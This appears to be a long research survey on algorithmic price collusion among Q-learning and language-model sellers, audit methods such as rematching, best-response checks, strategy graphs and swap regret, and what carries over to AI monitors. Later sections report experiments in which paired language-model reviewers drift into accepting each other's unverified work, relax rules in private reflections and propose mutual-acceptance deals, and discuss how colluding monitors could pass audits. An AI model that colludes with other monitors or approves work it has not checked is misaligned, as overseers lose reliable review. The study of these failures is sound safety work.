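Abada and Lambin argued in 2023 that the high prices come from weak exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) cites later work by Abada and others in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough did not collude. Calvano and colleagues' results do not fit this explanation neatly, because their profit index tended to be highest where exploration was most extensive. The timing of exploration also matters. Both of their sellers explore less over time on the same schedule, so in about half of the periods when one tries a random price, the other does too. A seller learns little from those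 trials about how a rival with a settled strategy would react.

Sellers can also get locked in to a price when experimentation ends. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove this for sellers whose Q-values all start at zero and whose exploration favours prices with higher Q-values. By chance, both sellers may charge the same high price in every period of experimentation. Only that price then has a positive Q-value, so both keep charging it forever once experimentation stops. Because they never undercut each other, they never learned that undercutting is profitable. Chica and colleagues use this one sequence of events to calculate a minimum probability of lock-in, which proves that lock-in can happen but not that it is common. Their argument works for any profitable price, including the competitive one, so the price the sellers end up charging depends on chance during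 experimentation.

This pure form of lock-in is unlikely to explain Calvano and colleagues' results, because random exploration alone tested each entry in their sellers' tables about 20 times. Spontaneous coupling also fits those results poorly, since Banchio and Mantegazza's sellers have no memory, and sellers without memory priced almost competitively in Calvano and colleagues' control experiment. But because both mechanisms can produce high prices without punishment, an auditor who sees only high prices cannot conclude that sellers are punishing each other.

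### Genuine and spurious collusion

In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) responded by separating two kinds of high prices. They call collusion genuine if reward and punishment keep prices high, so that undercutting would be unprofitable. They call it spurious if undercutting would be profitable but the algorithms have not learned this.

Their experiment compared two ways of exploring. One group of sellers tried prices at random, less and less often, as in the 2020 study. The other group started with unrealistically high estimates for every price. Each price a seller charged earned less than estimated, so the seller lowered its estimate and tried another price, until its estimates were realistic. The two products were identical and cost 1 each to make, and customers would pay up to 2.

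Sellers with no memory should undercut each other until hardly any profit remains. Those that explored at random did so and nearly always ended at 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Those that started with inflated estimates settled on much higher prices, as did sellers with inflated estimates that had a memory but gave almost no weight to the future. Sellers with a memory that explored at random and valued the future highly earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit. They punished forced price cuts, but neither group that started with inflated estimates did.

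Genuine collusion is a form of tacit coordination, since each seller's price depends on how the other would react. Spurious collusion is harder to classify. Lock-in resembles convergence, because both sellers end up with the same gap in their knowledge. Spontaneous coupling arises only between sellers that learn in the same market, because each one's errors depend on the other's past prices. Two monitors that share a blind spot would still have it if they had trained separately, but separate training would have prevented coupling.

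The distinction between genuine and spurious collusion relies heavily on the forced price cut, and den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel dispute what that test can show. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso summarise their argument: the rival may cut its price in response, both prices may return to their earlier levels, and the original cut may be unprofitable, even when the strategies are neither a punishment scheme nor an equilibrium (where neither seller could gain by changing its strategy). A proper test would have to check every possible departure by either seller. Den Boer and colleagues did this for a market with two prices, but with 15 prices there are far too many strategies to list. They also found no immediate reason to think that Q-learning would easily lead to collusion, according to Bichler and colleagues.

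Epivent and Lambin also found that the algorithms start a price war when a rival raises its price, as well as when it lowers it. Calvano and colleagues reply that this is compatible with genuine collusion, because a grim trigger strategy, which answers any departure from the agreed price with permanent competition, does the same. They admit that it is puzzling for an algorithm to learn this by trial and error. If the algorithms respond the same way to price increases and price cuts, their response to a cut is weaker evidence that they are specifically deterring cuts.

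### What raises or lowers prices

Calvano and colleagues found that the profit index fell from 85 percent with two sellers to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. Differences in cost had a modest effect, and the index was still 71 percent when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's. The index fell below 60 percent when one seller kept entering and leaving the market at random.

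The timing of price changes can matter more. In most of these experiments, both sellers change their prices at the same moment. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, varied how often the two sellers' updates coincided. When updates rarely coincided, collusion almost disappeared among sellers with no memory. Spontaneous coupling explains why: a seller that returns to the high price alone earns little, because its rival is still charging the low price, so it lowers its price again. In one run, Conjeaud and colleagues let two sellers settle into the usual cycle and then switched them to separate update times. The sellers never returned to charging high prices together.

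For sellers with a memory, the effect of timing depended on what they could observe. When each seller knew only the average price its rival had charged since the seller's own last update, updating at different times removed most of the collusion and nearly all signs of punishment. When each could see the rival's current price, the collusion and punishment remained. Conjeaud and colleagues therefore suggest that online marketplaces give pricing algorithms average prices over time instead of current prices.

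The choice of algorithm also affects prices. Bichler and colleagues tested bandit algorithms, which learn only from the profit on the price they have just charged and ignore rivals' past prices. Most types ended at or near competitive prices. The exception was the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which favours actions that still have a good chance of proving best, but it kept prices high only when every seller used the same version. The effect was much weaker with more than three sellers, and prices quickly became competitive when sellers used different algorithms.

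Identical UCB algorithms can keep prices high because they tend to try the same prices at the same time. In the market described above, a seller whose rival always matches its price would earn a profit of 0.337 at a price of 1.925 and 0.223 at 1.473. It would never observe the profit of 0.353 available from undercutting. These sellers harm their customers because they are alike. They neither punish each other nor try to predict each other, so this is a clear case of convergence.

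### Language models as sellers

Q-learning needs so many periods to learn that firms may find it impractical. A language model can set prices straight away from written instructions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran two GPT-4 agents, in runs of 300 periods, in a market much like that of Calvano and colleagues. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices along with its own sales and profits, and it wrote plans and insights for its next turn. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not tell it that its competitor was a computer.

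Prices rose above the competitive level under both sets of instructions that Fish and colleagues tried. One set repeated that profit came first. The other encouraged experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Across 21 runs of each, the first set led to clearly higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. When asked, agents given the first set consistently said that undercutting sells more, so the hint about lower prices would have given them no new information. A firm could therefore raise prices unintentionally by using harmless-looking instructions. The basic result also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

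The agents sometimes warned against price wars in their plans, and Fish and colleagues tested whether these warnings affected prices. They reset finished runs to an early period, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, deleted its insights and let it set a price. Over 3,024 trials, prices averaged 0.039 higher than in the original runs, about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. Since the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects, deleting the insights is unlikely to have caused the change.

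The test shows that concern about price wars can raise an agent's prices, but the effect is small. It also gives little evidence of whether the two agents were responding to each other. To measure this, Fish and colleagues tracked how each agent's price followed its competitor's. Under the instructions that led to the highest prices, a competitor's cut of 10 cents predicted a cut of about 1 cent in the next period. Under the other instructions, the same cut predicted one of about a fifth of a cent. Some tacit coordination seems likely, but both agents ran on the same model with the same instructions, so a shared habit of keeping prices steady could also explain a good part of the result.

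In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents differ. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. The instructions gave patient agents a long time horizon and short-sighted agents a short one.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
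| One with more data on the rival's past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These percentages are not values of the collusion index. For scale, in Calvano and colleagues' market the monopoly price is 31 percent above the competitive price.

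Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience and data make collusion fragile. The patience result may have a simpler explanation. A short-sighted agent prices competitively anyway, so the mixed pair's 10 percent, which is close to the midpoint between 22 and 0, may just be an average of one agent's high prices and the other's low ones. The data result is stronger evidence, because both agents had the same goal and one just found it harder to see what the other was doing. This fits the theory that a seller must detect price cuts before it can punish them.

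A difference in model size did not help customers. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one tended to follow, although they took longer to settle than two models of equal size. An auditor should therefore not assume that two monitors will act independently just because one is larger.

### What carries over to monitors

The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' experiments had separate Q-tables, earned separate profits and exchanged no messages, yet they learned to charge high prices that harmed their customers. Two monitors trained on separate rewards could likewise learn to let the same faults through, so the absence of messages between them is weak evidence that they aren't colluding. Suppose one colluding pair in ten leaves a message that an auditor could find, and innocent pairs never do. Finding no message then lowers the odds of collusion by only 10%.

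The incentives carry over less well. A seller can gain by undercutting, so its failure to do so needs explaining. When monitors earn a reward for agreeing, neither gains by flagging a doubtful item that the other passes, so both can keep passing such items without either having to punish the other for deviating. If an auditor imitated the forced price cut by making one monitor flag a doubtful item, the other might not react, but that would not show that the pair wasn't colluding. The test is more informative if each monitor earns a reward for every fault it catches, because a monitor that stays silent then gives up a reward.

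Monitors also differ from these sellers in how they learn. The Q-learners met the same rival hundreds of thousands of times and changed their strategy as they went. A language model that reviews code usually has fixed weights while it works, so it would have to learn to coordinate in training or from notes carried between tasks. Fish and colleagues' pricing agents kept such notes and reached high prices within 300 periods, so a short working history does not rule out coordination.

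An operator can easily copy the control without memory by hiding each monitor's past verdicts from the other. If the shared misses continue, punishment is probably not sustaining them. The experiments on timing suggest a further precaution for monitors that are still learning from rewards. The operator can update them at different times and show neither the other's current verdicts.

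## Tests on trained pricing policies: new partners, best responses and regret

An auditor with access to trained agents can test them directly instead of relying on the prices they charged. With learning switched off, each agent is a fixed decision rule, or frozen policy, that the auditor can put in any situation with any partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this with 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers that they had trained in the market used by Calvano and colleagues. They confirmed that prices were high but found little sign that this was because the sellers punished each other's price cuts, which Calvano and colleagues believed was the reason.

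### Looking for a punishment rule

They first repeated the original test, the forced one-period price cut, and reproduced the original pattern. The rival cut its own price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and 98 percent of the pairs returned to their earlier prices, after about five periods on average.

When they instead forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival again cut its price, as Epivent and Lambin had found earlier. In 960 pairs, the rival's price fell on average from 1.78 to about 1.51 before both prices recovered. A punishment scheme could still produce this response. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) describes a collusive equilibrium in which both sellers charge the middle of three prices. If either seller raises or lowers its price, both charge the lowest price for one period and then return to the middle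 one.

The return to high prices is weak evidence too. When both policies are frozen and the sellers remember one period, their current prices determine their next prices. Each of the 225 possible price pairs therefore leads to exactly one next pair, and every path ends in either a pair that repeats forever or a cycle. In 914 of the trained pairs of sellers (89 percent), all 225 starting price pairs led to the same repeating pair or cycle, so these sellers would return to their usual prices after any disturbance.

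Part of this comes from the set-up rather than from training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers, and these pairs returned to their earlier prices after 70 percent of forced cuts, compared with 99 percent for trained pairs. The random pairs took 14 periods on average to return, compared with five for trained pairs. But a working punishment scheme can also produce a single ending, as all 25 fully collusive equilibria in Eschenbaum and Meylahn's three-price market do.

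Another test paired each agent with a scripted rival that kept its price high until the agent undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Both started at a cooperative price, so the agent only had to keep its own price up to maintain cooperation. Of the 2,048 agents, 77 percent undercut the rival within four periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the agents have no working model of their opponent. That conclusion may be too strong, because a frozen agent cannot learn about a new rival, and if it had settled on a different price in training, the starting point was also unfamiliar.

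They also inspected the tables. A seller that responds sensibly to its rival should charge more when the rival charges more. But the average rank correlation between the two prices was only 0.18, and it ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across agents. Late in training, the agents keep encountering the same few situations, so their responses to other situations are poorly trained.

The table's size is not the cause, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishment rules by hand in the same format and both worked as intended. One punishes for as long as the rival undercuts, and the other never stops punishing once it starts.

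### Whether cheating would pay

A threat deters cheating only if the cheat ends up worse off. The one-period price cut left the cheat worse off in 92 percent of pairs. The cheat gained 0.035 on average in the first period and lost 0.208 afterwards, with later losses discounted.

This test lets the cheat choose very little, however. After one period it goes back to its old policy and joins in the price war. To find out what a seller could earn if it also chose every later price, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze the partner's policy and solved this equation for all 225 situations:

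value of s = highest, over the 15 prices, of [profit now + 0.95 × value of s′]

Here s is the current situation and s′ is the one that follows, given the partner's known response. The solution is the best possible plan against that partner, which economists call a best response. It raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already doing as well as they could, and only one pair had two such agents.

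At the average price of 1.775, undercutting a partner that never responded would raise profit by only about 10 percent. The larger gain suggests that the best plans often do more than undercut, perhaps by first steering the partner towards higher prices.

The partner's response therefore deters a seller from cutting its price once and going straight back to its old prices, but it doesn't deter a sustained deviation. In the terms Calvano and colleagues introduced in 2023, the collusion is genuine with respect to the single cut and spurious with respect to the sustained deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because neither seller ever tries the deviation that would be profitable.

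The older reading is still defensible. To find the best plan, a seller would have to know its partner's response in all 225 situations. No real competitor knows that much, and a threat can deter one that doesn't. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions neither seller could gain by changing its strategy, judged at the prices the sellers actually reached. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute this, but as they understand the calculation, it checked single price changes, which can fail to raise profit even when a longer plan would raise it.

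The training also differed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their pairs for a fixed two million periods and restarted them from random prices every 10,000, whereas Calvano and colleagues trained until strategies stopped changing. In five pairs trained under the original rules, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 percent. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but longer training seems to remove some of the mistakes. If punishment played no part, it would also be hard to explain why prices in the original study fell when sellers had no memory or cared little about the future. All this evidence comes from one simulated market and one simple learning method.

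### Pairing agents with strangers

Rematching pairs a trained agent with a partner it has never met. When Calvano and colleagues did this, they let the agents keep learning. The profit index fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. Such a test mixes the effects of what the agents learned before rematching with the effects of what they learned afterwards.

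Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, separated the two by switching learning off. Their sellers chose from 20 prices, and the collusion index in the original pairs was between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on costs. When the frozen agents were paired with agents trained under identical conditions but with a different random seed, prices fell on average to the competitive level and stayed there. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found nearly as large a fall, from 0.669 to 0.134, in 2,000 random matchings.

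Even when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price, the index was only 0.138, so being used to different prices cannot fully explain the agents' failure. The matched agents still differed in how they reacted to every other price. Eschenbaum and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that each agent had learned responses that suited one particular partner.

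Two agents that fail to keep prices high with new partners may still have had a punishment scheme with each other. Many different schemes can support the same high price, and two agents that follow different ones may set off each other's punishments by accident. The failure shows that the arrangement depends on the particular pair, so an auditor can't find it by examining one agent alone.

Eschenbaum and colleagues then let the rematched agents update their tables again, without random exploration. Collusion returned to a fairly high level, but so slowly that the researchers doubt firms could wait for it in a real market. The original training had taken more than two million rounds on average.

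In a further experiment, each agent could see only its own last price. In some cost settings these agents also learned to charge high prices, and they kept them almost unchanged when paired with new partners. Once such an agent's policy is frozen, its prices don't depend on its rival's behaviour, so it cannot be punishing that rival. Behaviour that survives rematching may therefore be convergence. Eschenbaum and colleagues instead conclude that competition authorities should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms before deploying them.

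In a larger market, an auditor could replace a single seller. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) analyses a market in which the cheapest seller wins every customer and prices run from 0 (competitive) to 1. One seller, which had earned no more than the median profit, switches to a strategy that in the long run does at least as well as the best fixed price. The paper proves that the average market price then falls to at most (ln N + 1) ÷ N, where N is the number of sellers. With ten sellers the limit is 0.33, but with two it is 0.85, which barely constrains prices. The result assumes that the other sellers' strategies don't depend on who has switched. If they do, prices can stay high in a market of any size.

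### Reading a map of the agents' responses

The 225 situations and the steps between them form a map, which Eschenbaum and Meylahn call a strategy graph. An auditor draws it by recording the price each frozen agent would set after every possible pair of last prices. The auditor does not need the source code, the training data or any estimate of costs and demand. The method then uses only the map's shape and ignores the prices.

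Eschenbaum and Meylahn worked out which shapes to look for by studying a market with three prices and nine situations, where they could list all 101 equilibria. In the competitive example below, both sellers charge the lowest price whatever has happened. In the collusive example, every departure from the usual price leads first to a round at the lowest price. The last column gives each feature's correlation with the profit-based collusion index in 1,800 pairs of Q-learning sellers with 15 prices.

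| Feature of the map | Competitive example | Collusive example | Correlation with collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most situations whose path to the ending runs through any one situation | 1 | 8 | +0.67 |
| Situations that lead directly to the ending | 9 | 2 | −0.67 |
| Average number of steps to the ending | 0.89 | 1.67 | +0.57 |

A correlation of 0.67 means the feature accounts for about 45 percent of the variation in the index. The researchers created most of that variation by changing how much the sellers valued future profit. As a check, they pooled 500 trained pairs (average index 0.65) with 500 rematched ones (0.14). The first two correlations remained strong, at +0.69 and −0.60, but the one for the number of steps dropped to +0.18.

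These results give the older reading some support. Among the most collusive pairs of patient sellers, a single situation typically lay on nearly every path back to the usual prices, as it would if the sellers had to go through a punishment first. The shape of the map does not show whether prices in that situation are low, but an auditor who has queried the agents already has those prices and should check them.

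Eschenbaum and Meylahn present the method as a screen because they have no cutoff that separates guilty pairs from innocent ones, and because an operational constraint, as well as collusion, could create a bottleneck. The screen can also miss collusion. In 27 of the 28 equilibria it classes as competitive, the sellers could also keep the price high until the first departure from it, after which they would never return to it. Trained agents rarely behaved this way.

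The number of questions an auditor would need to ask can become unmanageable. Three sellers with 15 possible prices each and a memory of two periods have more than 11 million possible situations. The auditor must also make sure that the policy it tests is the one the firm uses.

### What swap regret measures

Regret audits do not require access to the agent, only to records that it keeps while it works. Regret is the extra profit a seller could have earned with other prices, given what its rivals charged and what customers wanted. The simplest version, external regret, compares the seller's profit with that of the best single price. Swap regret takes each price the seller used and finds the best replacement for it:

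swap regret = (1 ÷ number of rounds) × sum over prices p of [the most extra profit from charging one other price in every round in which the seller charged p]

A price contributes zero if no replacement helps. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) shows with an example why the difference matters. Each round, two sellers compete for one customer, who values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. Seller 1 has a cost of 0.10 and can tell when a customer values both products at 0.50 or less. The sellers collude, with seller 2 always charging 0.66 and seller 1 charging 0.30 to these low-value customers and 0.66 to everyone else.

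| Seller 1's prices | Profit per round |
|---|---|
| 0.30 to low-value customers, 0.66 to others (what it did) | 0.178 |
| 0.52 to everyone (the best single price) | 0.177 |
| 0.30 to low-value customers, 0.60 to others | 0.191 |

No single price would have earned seller 1 more, so it has no external regret and would pass an audit based on external regret. Its swap regret is at least 0.013, because it would have earned more by charging less whenever it charged 0.66.

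In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), Hartline explains why low swap regret is a suitable test of competitive conduct. Any seller can achieve it with existing algorithms, whatever its rivals do. It also leaves sellers free to use what they know. For example, hotels that all charge more on weekdays because demand is higher have done nothing wrong, even though their prices move together. If every seller's swap regret shrinks towards zero, their prices approach an outcome where each is the best response to the current market, so no seller is avoiding a price cut for fear of later punishment.

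The best-response check accounts for how a rival would react, while swap regret holds the rival's prices fixed. Two sellers that both charge 1.775 in Calvano and colleagues' market each have a swap regret of about 0.03 per period, because a lower price would have earned more. Their regret would be the same whether a real threat of retaliation held them back or they had never discovered that undercutting is profitable. A regret audit cannot distinguish these cases, though a regulator who wants lower prices may not mind.

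### What a regret audit can certify

Sales records show how much a seller sold at the price it charged, but not how much it would have sold at other prices. Hartline and colleagues estimate the missing sales using the randomness in the pricing algorithm. For every round, the seller records the price, the quantity sold and the algorithm's probability of choosing each price. If the algorithm charges 0.60 at random in 5 percent of rounds, those rounds are a fair sample of demand at 0.60, and the audit counts each one 20 times.

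The 2024 audit works only if the algorithm gives every price some chance of being chosen in every round. A shop that always charges 2.99 and never 3.00 could not pass without changing its algorithm. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes this requirement. For a price the algorithm never charges, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much as at the next lower price it does charge. Demand does not rise with price, so this is the highest sales figure consistent with the records. The seller passes only if its regret is low even under that assumption.

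The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's costs either, so it uses whichever cost in a plausible range gives the lowest regret. A pass means that, for some plausible cost, the seller's prices were close to the best reply to the market it faced.

This can let colluding sellers pass. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers without memory for a million rounds. The sellers mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the highest competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller fails if the auditor knows its cost but passes if the auditor thinks 0.30 is possible. Hartline and colleagues recommend investigating costs separately.

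A pass also covers only the run that the auditor examined. A seller that tossed a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one would pass whenever it ended up using the competitive one. Hartline and colleagues accept this limitation because they show that no test based on observed data alone can judge the algorithm itself.

The result of a regret audit doesn't prove either that sellers colluded or that they acted independently. Xu and colleagues showed that sellers can coordinate and still pass, and a seller that is bad at setting prices will fail because it also has high regret.

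The guarantees require a lot of data. Suppose there are ten possible prices up to 1, the algorithm charges each at least 5 percent of the time, and the threshold is 0.01. For 95 percent confidence, the formula in the 2025 paper gives about seven billion rounds. Fewer may be enough, and the simulation used far fewer, but Hartline and colleagues see the method as better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

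### Rules and habits in monitors

Two monitors that regularly let the same faults through may each be following a rule they would apply with any partner, or they may have a habit that appears only when they are paired with each other. Their joint record can look the same in both cases, so the auditor has to intervene to tell them apart.

Suppose monitors A and B both miss the same 60 of 1,000 planted faults. The auditor then pairs A with C, which has the same underlying model and training as B but has never worked with A. If A and C also share about 60 misses, the cause is something each monitor brings to any pairing, which could be a blind spot or a rule such as passing everything from a certain author. If they share only 30, about half of the original overlap depended on A and B's history together. The comparison is fair only if B and C miss the same number of faults when working alone.

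The auditor should also stop the monitors from updating their weights or writing notes during the test. Otherwise a new pair may form its own habit before the count is finished, as Cahyono's agents did within a few episodes of getting a new partner.

If A becomes more lenient after B flags a doubtful item, A may seem to be punishing B for breaking a deal. The auditor can test this with a counterpart to the forced price rise, by making B unexpectedly pass an item that it would normally flag. If A reacts in the same way, it is probably responding to surprise rather than punishing B.

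Regret is easier to calculate for monitors than for sellers when the faults are planted, but it is not very informative if the monitors give only pass/fail verdicts. Suppose a monitor passes 940 items, of which 20 are faulty. Replacing every "pass" with "flag" would catch the 20 faults but also raise 920 false alarms, so the monitor has no swap regret even if it let all 20 through on purpose.

Risk scores make the test more sensitive. If the monitor rated 15 of those items at 8 out of 10 but passed them anyway, and 12 of the 15 were faulty, it would have done better to flag every item with that score. A blind spot cannot explain why it passed them, because it had information it did not act on. This test would not catch a monitor that also falsified its scores.

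## Experiments in which AI agents check each other's work

In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) had pairs of language models review each other's work over ten episodes. In each episode, both agents first do a task of their own, such as looking for a bug in code or answering a question from a database. They then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. Under the impossible rule described earlier, an agent may accept only on the basis of its partner's complete log (the record of every tool the partner used), which is too long to send even over five rounds of messages.

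Both agents earn 10 points for each correct verdict, regardless of what is in the log, so accepting correct work earns points even if nobody has checked it. After each episode the agents learn whether their verdicts were right, and each writes a private reflection that stays in its memory.

In 93.6 percent of runs across ten models, the two agents accepted each other's work in at least one episode. *PROVE* breaks down the published records by model, using ten of the 50 task sequences. Both agents accepted in 14 percent of episodes with Gemma 4 31B, the most compliant model, and in 85 percent with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more of its own tasks than any other model, yet both agents still accepted in 82 percent of its episodes.

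### Two ways it begins

Shi and colleagues found that mutual acceptance began either with an explicit agreement in the chat or with one agent privately relaxing the rule. They used a language model to identify agreements in the messages. It counts an exchange as an agreement only if one agent promises to accept and the other replies with the same promise, or if one agent proposes a shared rule and the other expressly adopts it.

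Agents relax the rule privately, in their reflections. One agent followed the rule for a few episodes and learned each time that its verdict had been wrong. By the fourth episode it had written, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". Among 100 Qwen3.6 agents in the published records, 98 wrote such a reflection before they first accepted without the log. After such a reflection, an agent that had been rejecting accepted next time in 64 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent after any other reflection. For Claude Opus 4.6, these figures were 97 percent and zero.

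The first case is an agreement in the ordinary legal sense. The second looks like parallel conduct, because two agents that receive the same feedback can reach the same conclusion independently. Neither agent needs a promise from the other, since accepting usually earns more reward whatever the partner does. But an agent also earns points when its partner accepts its correct work, which may be why some agents proposed a deal.

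The two are harder to separate than their labels suggest, because "private relaxation" covers every case in which the judge finds no agreement. A court that followed *Interstate Circuit*, the case of the film distributors, might count some of the unanswered proposals as agreements too. *PROVE* also quotes an agent that considered, in a private reflection, whether to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine". In the next episode it accepted after its partner had signalled approval, and cited their "mutual agreement". Its verdict depended on what it expected its partner to do, so this was at least tacit coordination.

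### Why accurate feedback rewards unchecked approval

*PROVE* explains the drift by comparing the average points for accepting and rejecting. If the partner's work is correct with probability p and the log has not arrived, accepting earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p). The Qwen agents solved about 87 percent of their tasks, so accepting earned about 8.7 points and rejecting about 1.3. An agent that followed the rule was therefore told it was wrong most of the time. Of the agents still rejecting work when the log was missing, 30 percent accepted without it after the first such correction, and 83 percent of the rest did so after the third. Every agent had accepted without the log by the sixth episode.

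An operator might try to fix this by penalising the approval of faulty work. Let accepting earn +1 if the work is correct and −(1 + λ) if it is faulty, while rejecting earns −1 and +1. Rejecting without the log is then the better choice only if

λ > (4p − 2) ÷ (1 − p)

The extra penalty λ must exceed about 11 at p = 0.87, but it must exceed 36 at p = 0.95 and 196 at p = 0.99. As the workers improve, grading a reviewer's verdicts becomes a weaker incentive for it to check their work. Ordinary code review has the same problem, because most changes are fine and a reviewer that approves everything is usually right.

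Feedback like this is a common cause that can lead both agents to approve each other's work in nearly every run, even if neither pays attention to the other. It can also mislead an auditor who tests for independence. In *PROVE*'s run of the untrained Qwen model, agents accepted without the log in 72.5 percent of verdicts. If the two agents' verdicts were unrelated, both would do so in 53 percent of episodes, but the observed figure was 65 percent. Part of that gap must come from timing, because both agents start by rejecting and almost always accept after the sixth episode. Episode number plays the same role here as item difficulty did earlier. An auditor could allow for it by pairing each agent's verdict with one from an agent in a different run at the same episode.

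### Changing one condition at a time

To find out what keeps mutual acceptance going, Cahyono used the same game with only code tasks and two rounds of messages instead of five. Each of 45 pairs, 15 from each of three models, played until both agents had accepted for the second time. Cahyono then saved the pair's history and resumed it many times, changing one condition each time, so that every pair could be compared with itself. The study comprises 1,325 runs. The table shows how often both agents accepted after the change.

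| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty for accepting without the log, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
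| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not accept each other's work in any of 450 episodes. The reward is therefore needed to start the behaviour, but memory can sustain it. One Gemini agent, told that the reward had ended, wrote that "strict adherence led to failure, while a pragmatic approach was rewarded", and said it was torn before accepting the work.

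The unexplained penalty may have had a weak effect because the agents could not easily detect which choice was better. If partners are right 87 percent of the time, the penalty lowers the expected value of accepting from 8.7 points to −1.3, while rejecting is worth 1.3. The agents had only four episodes to notice this 2.6-point difference, and their total also depended on their partner's verdict. The audit message, by contrast, told them which rule they had broken, and GPT-6-Luna's rate fell in all 15 histories.

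The strength of the habit also depends on the task. In a small follow-up, GPT-6-Luna pairs answered questions from a database instead of checking code. They kept accepting in 12 of 25 episodes when the reward stopped without notice, but in only 1 of 25 when Cahyono told them it had stopped. These figures come from five pairs.

Once the channel could carry complete logs, agents in all three models rejected nearly all planted faulty work. Two agents that had agreed to approve each other's work regardless of quality would have had no reason to start rejecting it.

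### Whether the agents were only repeating themselves

Language models tend to continue the pattern in front of them, so an agent whose record is full of acceptances might keep accepting for that reason alone. Cahyono tested this with an "inertia control". He cut each history before the first mutual acceptance, leaving mostly rejections, and announced a new rule that allowed verdicts based on a summary. An agent that was only repeating its past verdicts would have kept rejecting, but 88 of the 90 first verdicts were acceptances, similar to the result for agents with no history.

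This control tests only whether agents will switch from rejecting to accepting. Their earlier feedback had consistently marked rejection as a mistake, so they had good reason to follow a rule that let them accept. The control doesn't test whether they would return to rejecting after the reward stops, which would go against the feedback they remember. The DeepSeek records also contained only about two rejections on average, so there was little pattern of rejection to break.

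A smaller experiment with five GPT-6-Luna pairs is more persuasive. Cahyono stopped the reward and varied how much of their history the agents could remember. Over the next ten episodes, pairs with their full history still accepted each other's work 72 percent of the time. Pairs that remembered only the last five episodes did so in 24 percent of the first five and in none after that, when the rewarded episodes had dropped out of memory. Remembering their own recent acceptances was not enough to keep them accepting. They seem to have needed a record of acceptance being rewarded.

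### Whether the partner matters

If two agents are coordinating, each one's conduct should depend on the other's. Replacing a partner tests this directly. When pricing agents were paired with unfamiliar partners, their high prices mostly collapsed. Cahyono wiped the memory of one agent in each pair and stopped the reward. The agent that kept its memory still accepted unverified work in 73 percent of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent with DeepSeek and 56 percent with Gemini. The agent whose memory was wiped never did. When Cahyono told the GPT-6-Luna agent that kept its memory that its new partner had no memory of earlier episodes, its rate was again 73 percent, and none of its 146 written explanations mentioned the change.

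*PROVE* provides a similar comparison with the reward still in place. An untrained Qwen agent accepted without the log in 72.5 percent of verdicts when its partner was also untrained, and in 69.0 percent when its partner had been trained to follow the rule and almost always rejected the agent's work. If the agent had been lenient in exchange for leniency, it should have been much less lenient with a partner that so rarely returned it. The observed drop was 3.5 points, though the confidence interval includes drops of up to 13.5 points.

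The partner did matter in some models, though. With the reward stopped, GPT-6-Luna's remaining agent accepted less often with a newcomer than with its old partner (73 percent versus 88), and Gemini's much less often (56 percent versus 100). Some of the earlier leniency may have depended on the old partner, or the newcomers' messages may have reminded the agents of the rule.

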